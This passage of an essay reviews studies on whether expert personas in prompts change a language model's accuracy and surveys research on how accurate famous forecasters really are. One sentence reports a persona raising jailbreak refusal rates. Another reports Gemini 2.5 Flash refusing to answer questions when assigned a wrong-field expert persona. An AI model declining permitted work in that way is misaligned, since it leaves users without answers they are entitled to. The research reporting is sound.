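A model may also have learned that experts in general sound sure. According to Tetlock, television producers prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup to one who thinks things will probably stay the same. Much of the text in which somebody speaks "as an expert" may therefore come from confident speakers. This stereotype would affect a prompt such as "You are a leading investor" as much as one that names Buffett.

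A researcher could test these explanations against each other by asking the same questions with a plain prompt, with a famous name, and with an invented name that has equally impressive credentials. If the invented expert is as overconfident as the famous one, the stereotype is probably enough to explain the overconfidence. If the famous name adds more, the researcher can look up forecasts that the real person published before the outcomes were known. Overconfident forecasts would suggest that the model is imitating the person faithfully, and well-calibrated ones would suggest that the curated record is the cause.

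The plain prompt is important to the test because, without it for comparison, a researcher could mistake the assistant's habits for the expert's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that assistant models are overconfident even without a persona, and *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* lists training that rewards confident answers as a separate bias.

### The expert's own writing

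One objection to this view is that a good predictor should distinguish how a person writes from how others write about that person. If a model is continuing what looks like a letter by Buffett, it should keep his hedges, such as his "so-so" rating of most of his decisions. Articles that exaggerate his record are evidence of how people write about Buffett, and the model does not have to use them to predict how he writes.

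This is a good objection, but whether it succeeds depends on which documents the prompt leads the model to imitate. The invented Buffett prompt described earlier put a weight of 0.3 on Buffett and 0.7 on people imitating him. Suppose Buffett's own text would give a company a 55% chance of beating the market and the imitators' text would give it 85%. The model's average confidence is 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 85% = 76%. If a page laid out like a Berkshire letter raised the weight on Buffett to 0.8, the average would fall to 61%. So the objection may hold for a prompt that looks like his writing but not for one that only uses his name.

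Whether the misses are left out also depends on the expert. Buffett has published dated letters for decades, so a model can learn what he wrote before he knew the results. For an economist whom most people know from a single warning about a crash, the model may have seen hundreds of articles about the warning and very little that the economist wrote. Memoirs and interviews are less reliable than dated forecasts, because the expert already knows the outcome and, if Fischhoff and Beyth are right, may remember having been more certain. Some experts hedged little in the first place. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that forecasters who draw on many ideas often use words like "however" and "although", while those with one big idea make unequivocal predictions.

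If a user asked a capable model how often a celebrated forecaster had been right, it might well answer that the famous successes are a biased sample because writers leave out misses. But that warning would be out of character for a forecaster making a confident prediction, so a model playing the forecaster might omit it.

There is a little evidence that personas admit mistakes. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the models' training cutoffs. One prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked for a probability. Another asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which Tetlock and the election forecaster Nate Silver discuss the question. The models sometimes wrote scenes in which the two men admitted that they had been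 wrong, so Lu added strong wording to the effect that they are never wrong. Those scenes don't fit a simple version of the view that a famous name brings only hits. However, both men have written a great deal about uncertainty and error, so this objection to the view should hold for them in particular.

Lu's added "never wrong" wording removed the misses by instruction, as selective retelling is supposed to do through the training text. With the script, the Brier score got worse for 11 of the 12 models, including OpenAI's o3, which went from 0.135 to 0.199. This fits the argument, but the script was also a piece of fiction while the other prompt was a direct request, and Lu did not test the script with invented names or report scores without the "never wrong" wording. Two of Anthropic's Claude models became markedly underconfident, so not all the errors looked like overconfidence.

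An earlier experiment with fiction had the opposite result. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) used versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021. They asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and reads out the inflation and unemployment rates for each of the past twelve months. For comparison, they asked for a scene in which an unnamed economics professor gives a lecture. GPT-4's figures were better in Powell's speech than in the professor's lecture, where the inflation figures were rarely accurate.

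This seems to support the use of famous names, but Powell's name also came with a different kind of speech and a job in which he would have the official figures. In the scene he was also supposed to report the data rather than forecast it, so his reputation as a forecaster may not have mattered. His inflation figures were, on average, closer to consumers' expectations in the University of Michigan's survey than to actual inflation. So here the model seems to have given Powell the ordinary expectations of the time, without the unusual foresight that a curated record would have led it to invent.

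## The view that naming an expert changes the manner of an answer and not its accuracy

The third view is that telling a model "You are Warren Buffett" barely changes its judgement. The model's replies mention thinking like an owner and holding for years, but it picks the companies it would have picked anyway and is correct about as often. Supporters rely less on theory than on experiments in which researchers asked a model the same questions with and without a persona and counted the right answers.

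*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions. Adding a persona to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) did not improve the answers.

### The Wharton tests

Google's guide still recommends assigning the model a role, and OpenAI's materials suggest "You are a world-class Python developer". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, tested this advice on six models from the two companies, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

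The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the subject score about 65%. The other set has 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, each with ten options. Some prompts described a world-class expert in the question's own field, and others an expert in a neighbouring or unrelated field. Three prompts described someone who knows little: a layperson, a young child, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. They asked every question 25 times with each prompt, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

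On GPQA, no expert persona reliably beat the plain prompt on any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young-child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). With dozens of comparisons, one or two such gains would be expected by chance.

On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona significantly improved the scores of five of the six models, and nine comparisons showed significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better with all five expert personas. The engineering expert, for example, added 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8). Basil and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. The five gains are also not fully independent, because they are all measured against the same plain-prompt score, and if that score happened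 to be low, every expert would seem to help.

These intervals extend about six or seven points on either side of the estimate, so the study can rule out the large gains many users hope for but would usually not detect a gain of two or three points.

The personas hurt performance more than they helped it. All three ignorant personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that the toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models. When the prompt named an expert from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, usually citing a lack of expertise.

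### Why it is easier to lower accuracy than to raise it

Supporters of the first view explain why a name should help with a sum over possible speakers, and the same sum can also explain this lopsided pattern. Suppose again that skilled writers are right 80% of the time and others 50%. If training as an assistant has already put 95% of the weight on skilled writers, the model is right 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5% of the time with a plain prompt. The best possible expert prompt could raise that by 1.5 points, while a prompt that moved all the weight to the other writers would lower it by 28.5 points.

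An expert prompt would then mostly ask the model to do what it already does. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton study, similarly told Knowledge at Wharton that people assumed personas would help when language models first came out, but that it "matters less today". This idea also fits the finding by Khan and colleagues that the word "amateur" makes answers worse.

### When a persona costs accuracy

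Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas made answers to factual questions less accurate. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions on 57 subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a label of a few words, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. With so many questions, even the short label's 3.6-point drop is far too large to be sampling error.

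In another of their examples, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a pair of ones falls short. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes that fall short and answered incorrectly.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to when a model learns each ability. It learns facts in pretraining, and tone, format and when to refuse in post-training. They suggest that a persona puts the model into a mode of following instructions that interferes with recalling facts. If so, longer descriptions should harm recall more and improve behaviour learned in post-training more, and they did both. With a "safety monitor" persona, a model refused 70.9% of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safety rules), up from 53.2%, which was twice the gain from the short label.

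The safety gains are fairly solid, since average refusal rates rose in all three ordinary assistant models in the main comparison. The writing gains are not solid. Hu and colleagues list writing among the tasks that personas improve, but with a matching persona the writing score rose for only one of five models, from 7.20 to 7.30 out of 10, and fell for the other four. Each score is based on ten questions marked by another language model.

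The size of the loss on MMLU varied enormously between models:

| Model | No persona | Persona matched to the subject | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |

The last two columns are close in most rows, so the harm seems to come from adding a persona, whoever it describes. Some of the drop in accuracy may not reflect lost knowledge. On social science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8% when the persona was just a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant", while random guessing would score about 25%. The team scored answers by comparing the probabilities that the model gave the letters A to D, so a persona that pulled the model towards one letter would lower its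 accuracy even without any loss of knowledge.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which had models write out their answers, found much less harm. It tested nine open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. With personas chosen to suit each question, such as "expert in ancient history", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did significantly better on about ten tasks and significantly worse on none. That is too many to be chance, and is the best evidence here against a strict version of the third view. However, with very specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B did worse on twice as many tasks as it did better on.

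Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or a favourite colour, and found losses of almost 30 points. Their measure takes the worst result among several names or colours, so it exaggerates the typical effect. Even so, a persona can change accuracy, and the evidence supports only the weaker claim that it cannot be relied on to improve it.

### What personas do change

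In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions on subjects from medicine to finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of 5 with the prompt type hidden. A generic expert prompt left accuracy at 4.05, raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. More detailed roles, chosen to fit each question, raised depth and lowered clarity further. The roles did best on requests for advice, and the plain prompt on requests for an explanation.

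This is almost exactly what the third view predicts, though a model grading an answer may mistake terminology for depth and miss factual errors. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had the same difficulty with eight newer models. It compared real requests in which users had assigned a role with the same requests without the role. Assigning the role raised expert depth by about 20 points on a 100-point scale for four Qwen models and 8 for GPT-5.4, but not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other judges confirmed the overall gain in depth but disagreed about whether the content became more or less correct.

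Personas also lowered the share of answers that met every explicit requirement, such as a word count or a banned word, by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. A program checked these requirements, so the result does not depend on a judge's taste. The persona answers also tended to contain more unsupported specifics. In one model, about a third of these were statistics and a quarter were names, such as those of people or institutions. The increase disappeared once Ji and colleagues allowed for length, so persona answers seem to contain more unsupported specifics mainly because they are longer. A reader who takes a precise figure as a sign of expertise could easily be misled.

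Researchers can check whether code is correct by running it. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 12 programming tasks, using biographies of three invented people. Opus wrote 30% less text as Ron, a minimalist engineer, and 16% more as Maya, a thorough one, but neither persona made the code pass more tests. As Linnea, a research librarian, Opus wrote no code in 12 of 60 replies, and the share of tests passed fell from 92% to 67%. GPT-5.5 wrote code as usual when answering as Linnea.

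Both models passed over 90% of the tests without a persona, so the study had little room to detect an improvement. It does show that imitating a character's manner can change the substance of an answer when the character would not do the task. The Buffett prompt that Kim and colleagues used includes his maxim about staying within one's circle of competence, so a model that followed it might decline to value a biotechnology company.

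### 2,368 synthetic economists

A model may already have learned the answers to factual and coding questions, so forecasts are closer to what users want from Buffett. In *Prompting for Policy*, Giulia Iadisernia and Carolina Camassa used GPT-4o to simulate the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They filtered a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of people down to 2,368 specialists in euro-area monetary policy. Each persona forecast inflation, core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), growth and unemployment in all 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to mid-2025, producing 118,400 sets of forecasts. The prompt also contained the bank's latest press release and recent economic data.

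For comparison, the researchers ran the same prompt 100 times per round without the persona description. This is fairer than comparing many personas with a single plain answer, because taking the median of many answers can itself reduce error. The typical errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Hansen and colleagues, however, found somewhat larger errors when they removed the personas from their simulation of the US survey.

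The personas also agreed with one another far more than real forecasters do. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation of their forecasts was 0.030 points in the median round, against 0.164 for the human panel. The interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) was zero, so in a typical round at least half of the personas gave exactly the same figure. Since the persona descriptions barely changed the forecasts, they had little chance of making them more accurate.

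Some of this agreement comes from how the researchers chose the personas. One filter kept only neutral descriptions and removed anyone "optimistic about" or "skeptical of" something. That would have excluded Buffett, along with the other people most likely to disagree with the consensus.

### From generic experts to Warren Buffett

None of these three main studies tested a famous name. Basil and colleagues and Hu and colleagues described kinds of expert, and Iadisernia and Camassa deleted every description that mentioned an individual, such as Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. This matters less for a physics problem, which has one right answer, because naming Richard Feynman is unlikely to help the model reach it more than asking for "a physics expert" does. It matters more for investing, because investors follow rival methods. Naming Buffett could change which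 companies the model chooses, and if his method works, it could make the choices better. Tests of generic experts provide little evidence about this effect.

The closest test using real experts is *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026), which gave an AI agent a file on one of four experts, including the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton. Judges who saw its answers to short, open questions picked the right expert 63% to 92% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 25% by chance. Recognition fell by 23 percentage points when the same questions came with a few pages of evidence. On engineering tasks with planted faults, the agent found 94% to 97% of the faults with or without a persona. The persona clearly conveyed the expert's voice, but the engineering tasks were too easy to show whether it also conveyed any of the expert's judgement.

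All three main studies also tested models trained beyond pretraining, so their results apply to chatbots but don't show that personas never affect accuracy in language models generally. A prompt may have more room to improve a model that has only been pretrained, as the early translation tests on GPT-3 suggest. The before-and-after comparison by Zhou and colleagues cannot settle this, because the opinions and choices they measured have no right answers. In a separate comparison with human surveys, they found that choosing the version that responded more strongly to personas could worsen the match with real people.

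Testing with questions that have known answers affects the Wharton and MMLU results most. Even if a persona adds no facts, it might change how a model weighs the facts it has, and forecasting consists mostly of weighing facts. The evidence on forecasts mostly favours the third view. The European simulation supports it, and *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that many kinds of prompts had a negligible effect. But the European comparison pooled all 50 rounds, and 44 of them came before the end of GPT-4o's training data. If the model partly remembered the outcomes, it could have done so with or without a persona, and that would hide a difference in judgement.

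Manner and substance are also hardest to separate in forecasts. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, the senior and junior personas gave systematically different inflation forecasts. The paper calls this effect "real but superficial" because it comes from patterns in text rather than from any change in economic beliefs. That may be right about the cause, but people who use a forecast act on the number. If a Buffett persona gives 70% where the plain model gives 55%, the name has changed the judgement, and only the outcomes of many such forecasts can show whether the change was an improvement.

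## How far famous experts' reputations depart from their measured accuracy

A user who asks for Warren Buffett's judgement assumes that it is good. Naming an expert can draw out better answers only if the expert is more accurate than the model is without the name, and the view that it draws out a reputation depends on that reputation being better than the expert's record. Checking either view requires experts whose predictions somebody recorded in advance and scored, including the misses. Few experts have such records, and hardly any of them are famous.

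### Tetlock's twenty-year test

Philip Tetlock describes the largest exercise of this kind in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics, including academics, journalists and intelligence analysts. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, according to Collins's notes on the book. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed.

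Accounts of the study differ on its size. The Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361 questions, while *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives some 28,000 predictions. The figures probably differ because each question had three possible outcomes. A third of 82,361 is about 27,450, so the larger figure looks like a count of the probabilities assigned to each outcome and the smaller one a count of questions.

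Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is higher when forecasters give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who always gives each outcome its long-run frequency is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show when an outcome is more or less likely than usual. The experts beat Berkeley undergraduates, but they barely beat a rule that gives each outcome 33%.

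What did separate better experts from worse ones was how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things and hedge. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary on a blog about forecasting and bias, reports one of the book's scores, on which the average expert gets zero and higher is better:

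| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation from recent trends | 0.035 |
| Statistical time-series models | 0.070 |

The best foxes explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs explained less than 7%. The statistical models averaged 47%, so the two kinds of expert differed less from each other than either did from the models.

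According to Shortform, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock deliberately asked the experts hard questions. This seems right, and Tetlock had a good reason, since questions with obvious answers cannot separate good forecasters from bad ones. But it means the scores understate what experts know about ordinary matters in their field. Tetlock himself told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that using his book to dismiss expert opinion about Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous" misreading. The experts were also anonymous volunteers, so nobody can look up a particular famous expert in the data.

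### Fame, confidence and the big hits

Tetlock found that experts' education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference to their accuracy. Fame was more strongly correlated with accuracy than any of these, and better-known experts did slightly worse. But according to Overcoming Bias the correlation was mild, and it was not statistically significant either.

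Later writers dropped those qualifications. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) called fame the one thing that consistently separated more accurate experts from less accurate ones. Swedroe, in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, called it the only predictor of accuracy, although the same article reports that thinking style mattered a great deal. Gardner, in *Clear, Confident, And Wrong*, wrote flatly that the more famous an expert is, the less accurate he is. The comparison with dart-throwing chimpanzees is also a retelling. No chimps took part, as Slate Star Codex notes, and the phrase caught on as a livelier way of saying "random".

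The evidence for a link between fame and overconfidence is better. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand "were more overconfident than their colleagues" who worked far from the limelight. Overconfidence was common among the other experts too. Tetlock told Shrink Rap Radio that when experts were 70% confident, the event happened about half the time, and that the gap was just as wide when they were 90% confident.

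Stafforini's *Balance foxes and hedgehogs* also quotes correlations from the book. Experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less prominent (r = 0.28). Squaring these correlations shows that thinking style is associated with about 14% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in prominence, so many prominent experts must be careful thinkers. Tetlock suspected that the causes run both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention.

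Hedgehogs matter more here than their scores suggest because, as Tetlock told WNYC, they make more than their share of the spectacular hits. Cochrane (2014) quotes the example of experts who foresaw the break-up of Yugoslavia but also wrongly expected civil war in Hungary and Romania.

Tetlock tested whether hedgehogs' few big hits could make up for their many misses. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, no reasonable scheme of extra credit for bold, correct forecasts was enough. Partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs more, but it took implausibly large amounts to close the gap.

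Hedgehogs are also worse at learning from their record. When a forecast failed, they shifted their beliefs by 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes, compared with 59% for foxes. When a forecast succeeded, they shifted by 80% and foxes by 60%. Their supporters help them excuse failed forecasts by saying that the event will still happen or that it was the right mistake to make. Hedgehogs also forecast less accurately inside their own speciality than outside it. If that holds for famous hedgehogs, it may be a poor choice to ask the persona about the subject that made the expert famous, however faithfully the model imitates the person.

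### When a correct call is a bad sign

Business-school researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the available information seldom predict them. Fang told NYU Stern, in *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, that such predictions come more often from people who overreact to signals.

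A simplified model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let *y* be next year's change in interest rates, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each forecaster sees a signal *s*, which is *y* plus an error that varies as much as *y* does. Half of the variation in the signal is noise, so the best forecast is *s*/2, with an average squared error of 0.5. An overreacting forecaster treats the signal as exact and forecasts *s*, with an average squared error of 1.

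Now call a rise of more than 2 extreme, which happens in 2.3% of years. The careful forecaster predicts one only when the signal is above 4, and the overreactor whenever it is above 2. When an extreme rise does come, the overreactor has predicted it 64% of the time and the careful forecaster 6% of the time. Even if only one forecaster in ten overreacts, the chance that a person who made a correct extreme call is an overreactor is

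$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.64}{0.1 \times 0.64 + 0.9 \times 0.062} \approx 0.53$$

The forecaster who overreacts is wrong in about four-fifths of their extreme predictions, but a magazine looking for someone who predicted a particular event has no reason to count those false alarms.

The result depends on the model's assumption that all forecasters have equally good information and differ only in how strongly they react to it. If some had much better information than others, a correct extreme call would count in a forecaster's favour. Data are needed to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

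Denrell and Fang's data include forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of roughly 50 economists. In the *Harvard Business Review* interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six, was the least accurate overall. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Denrell also described Sung Won Sohn, who made the closest prediction in the last period of the data. Sohn had correctly forecast high inflation when the consensus was low, and he credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

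These striking cases cover only two people over a short time. A critic at Daily Speculations complained that the survey data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and were already old when the study appeared. *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* provides some support from a survey about the German stock market, in which respondents whose forecasts varied more made larger errors.

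Bold forecasts may also be strategic. Denrell chose the *Wall Street Journal* panel because he thought its members had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the same newspaper's panel because then-recent work suggested that professionals may gain from making more extreme forecasts than accuracy alone would justify. An economist who publishes a bold number to get noticed may privately believe something more moderate, but a language model has access only to the published number.

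An extremist can look like the best forecaster when people check only the dramatic outcomes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters: one who made perfect use of the available information, one who always forecast the average, and one who added 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's predictions. The table shows the average size of their errors.

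| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect use of information | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Perfect forecast plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The third forecaster is nearly four times as inaccurate as the first overall but does better on the highest 5%. A writer who starts from a crash and looks back for the people who predicted it is judging forecasters by the right-hand column. Lerch and colleagues give examples of this from headlines after the 2008 financial crisis, such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so".

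A record can mislead in the same way when success brings more success. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US pop charts from 1980 to 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40th and 45th on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th did best with their next single, presumably because they had needed less luck. Radio play and word of mouth make a hit bigger, and media attention may likewise add to a famous forecaster's reputation.

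### Pundits with a score

Scored records of individual market commentators are scarce, but the group results are poor. Collaborative Fund's *Why We Listen To Bad Forecasts* puts the average error of S&P 500 forecasts at 14.7 percentage points a year, compared with 14.1 for assuming that the index always rises by its historical average. Zweig (2015) notes in *Can You See the Future?* that 98% of economists expected interest rates to rise in 2014, but rates fell. Moore, a researcher who worked with Tetlock, describes a survey in which forecasters gave ranges meant to contain the S&P 500's true return about 80% of the time. The ranges were too narrow and contained it less than a third of the time.

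Sports give a cleaner comparison between famous and obscure forecasters, because every game has a result. *For pundits, it's better to be confident* (Shannon, 2013) reports a study by Jadrian Wooten and a colleague that compared celebrities with verified Twitter accounts to amateurs who claimed some expertise. The celebrities were right 47% of the time and the amateurs 45%, both worse than a coin flip. But the celebrities scored 0.480 on the study's measure of confidence, while the amateurs scored 0.313. The researchers also estimated that confidence won a pundit far more followers than accuracy did. The celebrities were about as accurate as the amateurs but much more confident, which is roughly what Tetlock found among political experts.

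Even a celebrated correct call can be hard to score. The economist Nouriel Roubini is famous for warning of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2005, according to WBAA (2012), he warned that something bad would happen, quickly or slowly, between then and 2025. He also expected interest rates on US Treasury bonds to rise sharply and set off a panic, which did not happen. A scorer could fairly record one hit, record one hit and one miss, or refuse to score a forecast with a twenty-year window. An investor's returns are a stricter measure, so Buffett's reputation is better supported than a commentator's, though returns are weak evidence of his hit rate.

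### Kurzweil and his scorers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is one of the few futurists whose predictions outsiders have scored in bulk. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made many predictions for 2009 and 2019, and he later judged 86% of those for 2009 correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers assess the 2009 predictions, they rated roughly half right and half wrong, which Armstrong thought pretty good for ten-year predictions. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half were rated strongly wrong.

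Kurzweil's hit rate for 2009 is 86% or about 50%, depending on who scores his predictions. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's earlier post, offered several explanations. Kurzweil may have expressed himself unclearly, which would count against him, since most misread predictions will turn out false. Charitable readers will also count vague predictions as true that strict readers count as false. Scorers also disagree about where one prediction ends and the next begins. If a prediction has three parts and Kurzweil has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, he will average 80% when the parts are scored separately and 51% when all three must be right. One reader who required every part to be right put his score at 10–20%, while Armstrong's looser rule gave more than 50%.

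People also dispute how to grade predictions that come true late. Some of what Kurzweil expected for 2019, such as people routinely talking to computers in ordinary language, arrived a few years later. Someone interested in his sense of where technology was heading might count that as a hit, but an investor who had bet on the date would not. LeCompte lists "right, but at the wrong time" among the excuses Tetlock's experts gave. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to deny himself that excuse by attaching dates, running up to 2050, to the predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that he published on 1 January 2018. He began grading them every year in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He grades himself, but readers can check his grades against the dates.

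The people who score experts also make mistakes. In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that AI experts' predictions of when advanced AI would arrive were indistinguishable from other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed.

### Scientists, whose judgement almost nobody scores

Many of the experts people name in prompts are scientists, whose reputations rest mostly on discoveries that other scientists can check. People seldom score scientists' judgement about what is likely to be true. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope did so by asking 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at an online task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, but 96% of the individual experts did worse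 than that average. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank were no more accurate. Citations are about the best measure of academic fame available, so a user with this kind of question would do better to ask for the average forecast of many experts than for the forecast of the most eminent one.

When nobody has scored an expert's claims, later readers see only the record that editors and biographers kept. Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy. After he died in 1727, his heirs asked Thomas Pellet, a Fellow of the Royal Society, to decide which papers to publish, and Pellet marked many bundles "Not fit to be printed". The collected edition of the 1780s left the alchemy out. In the 1880s Cambridge University sorted the papers that Newton's heirs had given it, kept the mathematics and sent the alchemical manuscripts back. Most people learned how much he had written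 on alchemy only after the manuscripts were auctioned in 1936, so for two centuries most readers knew little about a large part of his working life.

Newton's alchemy was not a list of failed predictions, and some historians regard it as serious chemistry for its time. Scholars have since put his alchemical manuscripts online, and popular histories often tell the story, so a language model has probably read a good deal about it. Omissions from the record may matter more for scientists whose papers nobody has gone back to.

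In other cases, the errors are well remembered. Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the Nobel Peace Prize, then spent his last decades promoting large doses of vitamin C for colds and cancer. Trials in the general population found that regular doses shorten colds slightly but do not prevent them, and two Mayo Clinic trials found no benefit against advanced cancer. Lord Kelvin, who worked out the value of absolute zero, estimated that the Earth was 20 to 100 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Both errors were public, later evidence settled the questions, and the men's eminence makes the errors good stories.

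The biologist Paul Ehrlich's best-known failed prediction is remembered because he bet the economist Julian Simon money on it. Ehrlich predicted that a basket of commodities would rise in price over ten years as the population grew. Grossman (2026) recounts that all of them fell in price and that Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque in 1990. Ehrlich never conceded the larger point about population growth. In 2009 he said that the worst flaw of his book *The Population Bomb* might be that it was "much too optimistic about the future".

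Writers also invent failed predictions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes Kelvin as predicting that X-rays would "prove to be a hoax" and as calling heavier-than-air flying machines impossible, with no source for either. Nobody seems to have found the second remark in anything he wrote, but it exaggerates a real opinion, since he said in an 1896 letter that he had no faith in any form of flight except ballooning. By contrast, there is no good evidence that Thomas Watson of IBM expected a world market for about five computers, or that Charles Duell of the US Patent Office thought everything had already been invented. The retelling formula assumes that writers choose among predictions the expert really made. If some of an expert's blunders are invented, his recorded hit rate could be lower than his true one.

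### Superforecasters

Some forecasters owe their reputation to their measured accuracy. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group forecast the answers to hundreds of questions about world events. Typical questions were about whether something, such as a fatal incident in the South China Sea, would happen within the next year, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's Good Judgment Project, which collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers, won the tournament. Each year Tetlock and Mellers named the most accurate 2% or so of the volunteers superforecasters.

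Picking the top 2% of a large group of forecasters rewards luck as well as skill, so their later results are a better test of skill. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept their place from one year to the next. If the scores had been pure luck, about 2% would have. The roughly 30% who dropped out suggest that luck played some part.

Forecasters in the project were also much better calibrated than the political experts in Tetlock's earlier study. They were overconfident by about 3 percentage points overall, and by about 1 point when they had both training and a team, whereas the political experts were off by about 20 points at the confidence levels Tetlock quoted. Some of this improvement may come from the shorter questions and from frequent feedback, which the political experts never had.

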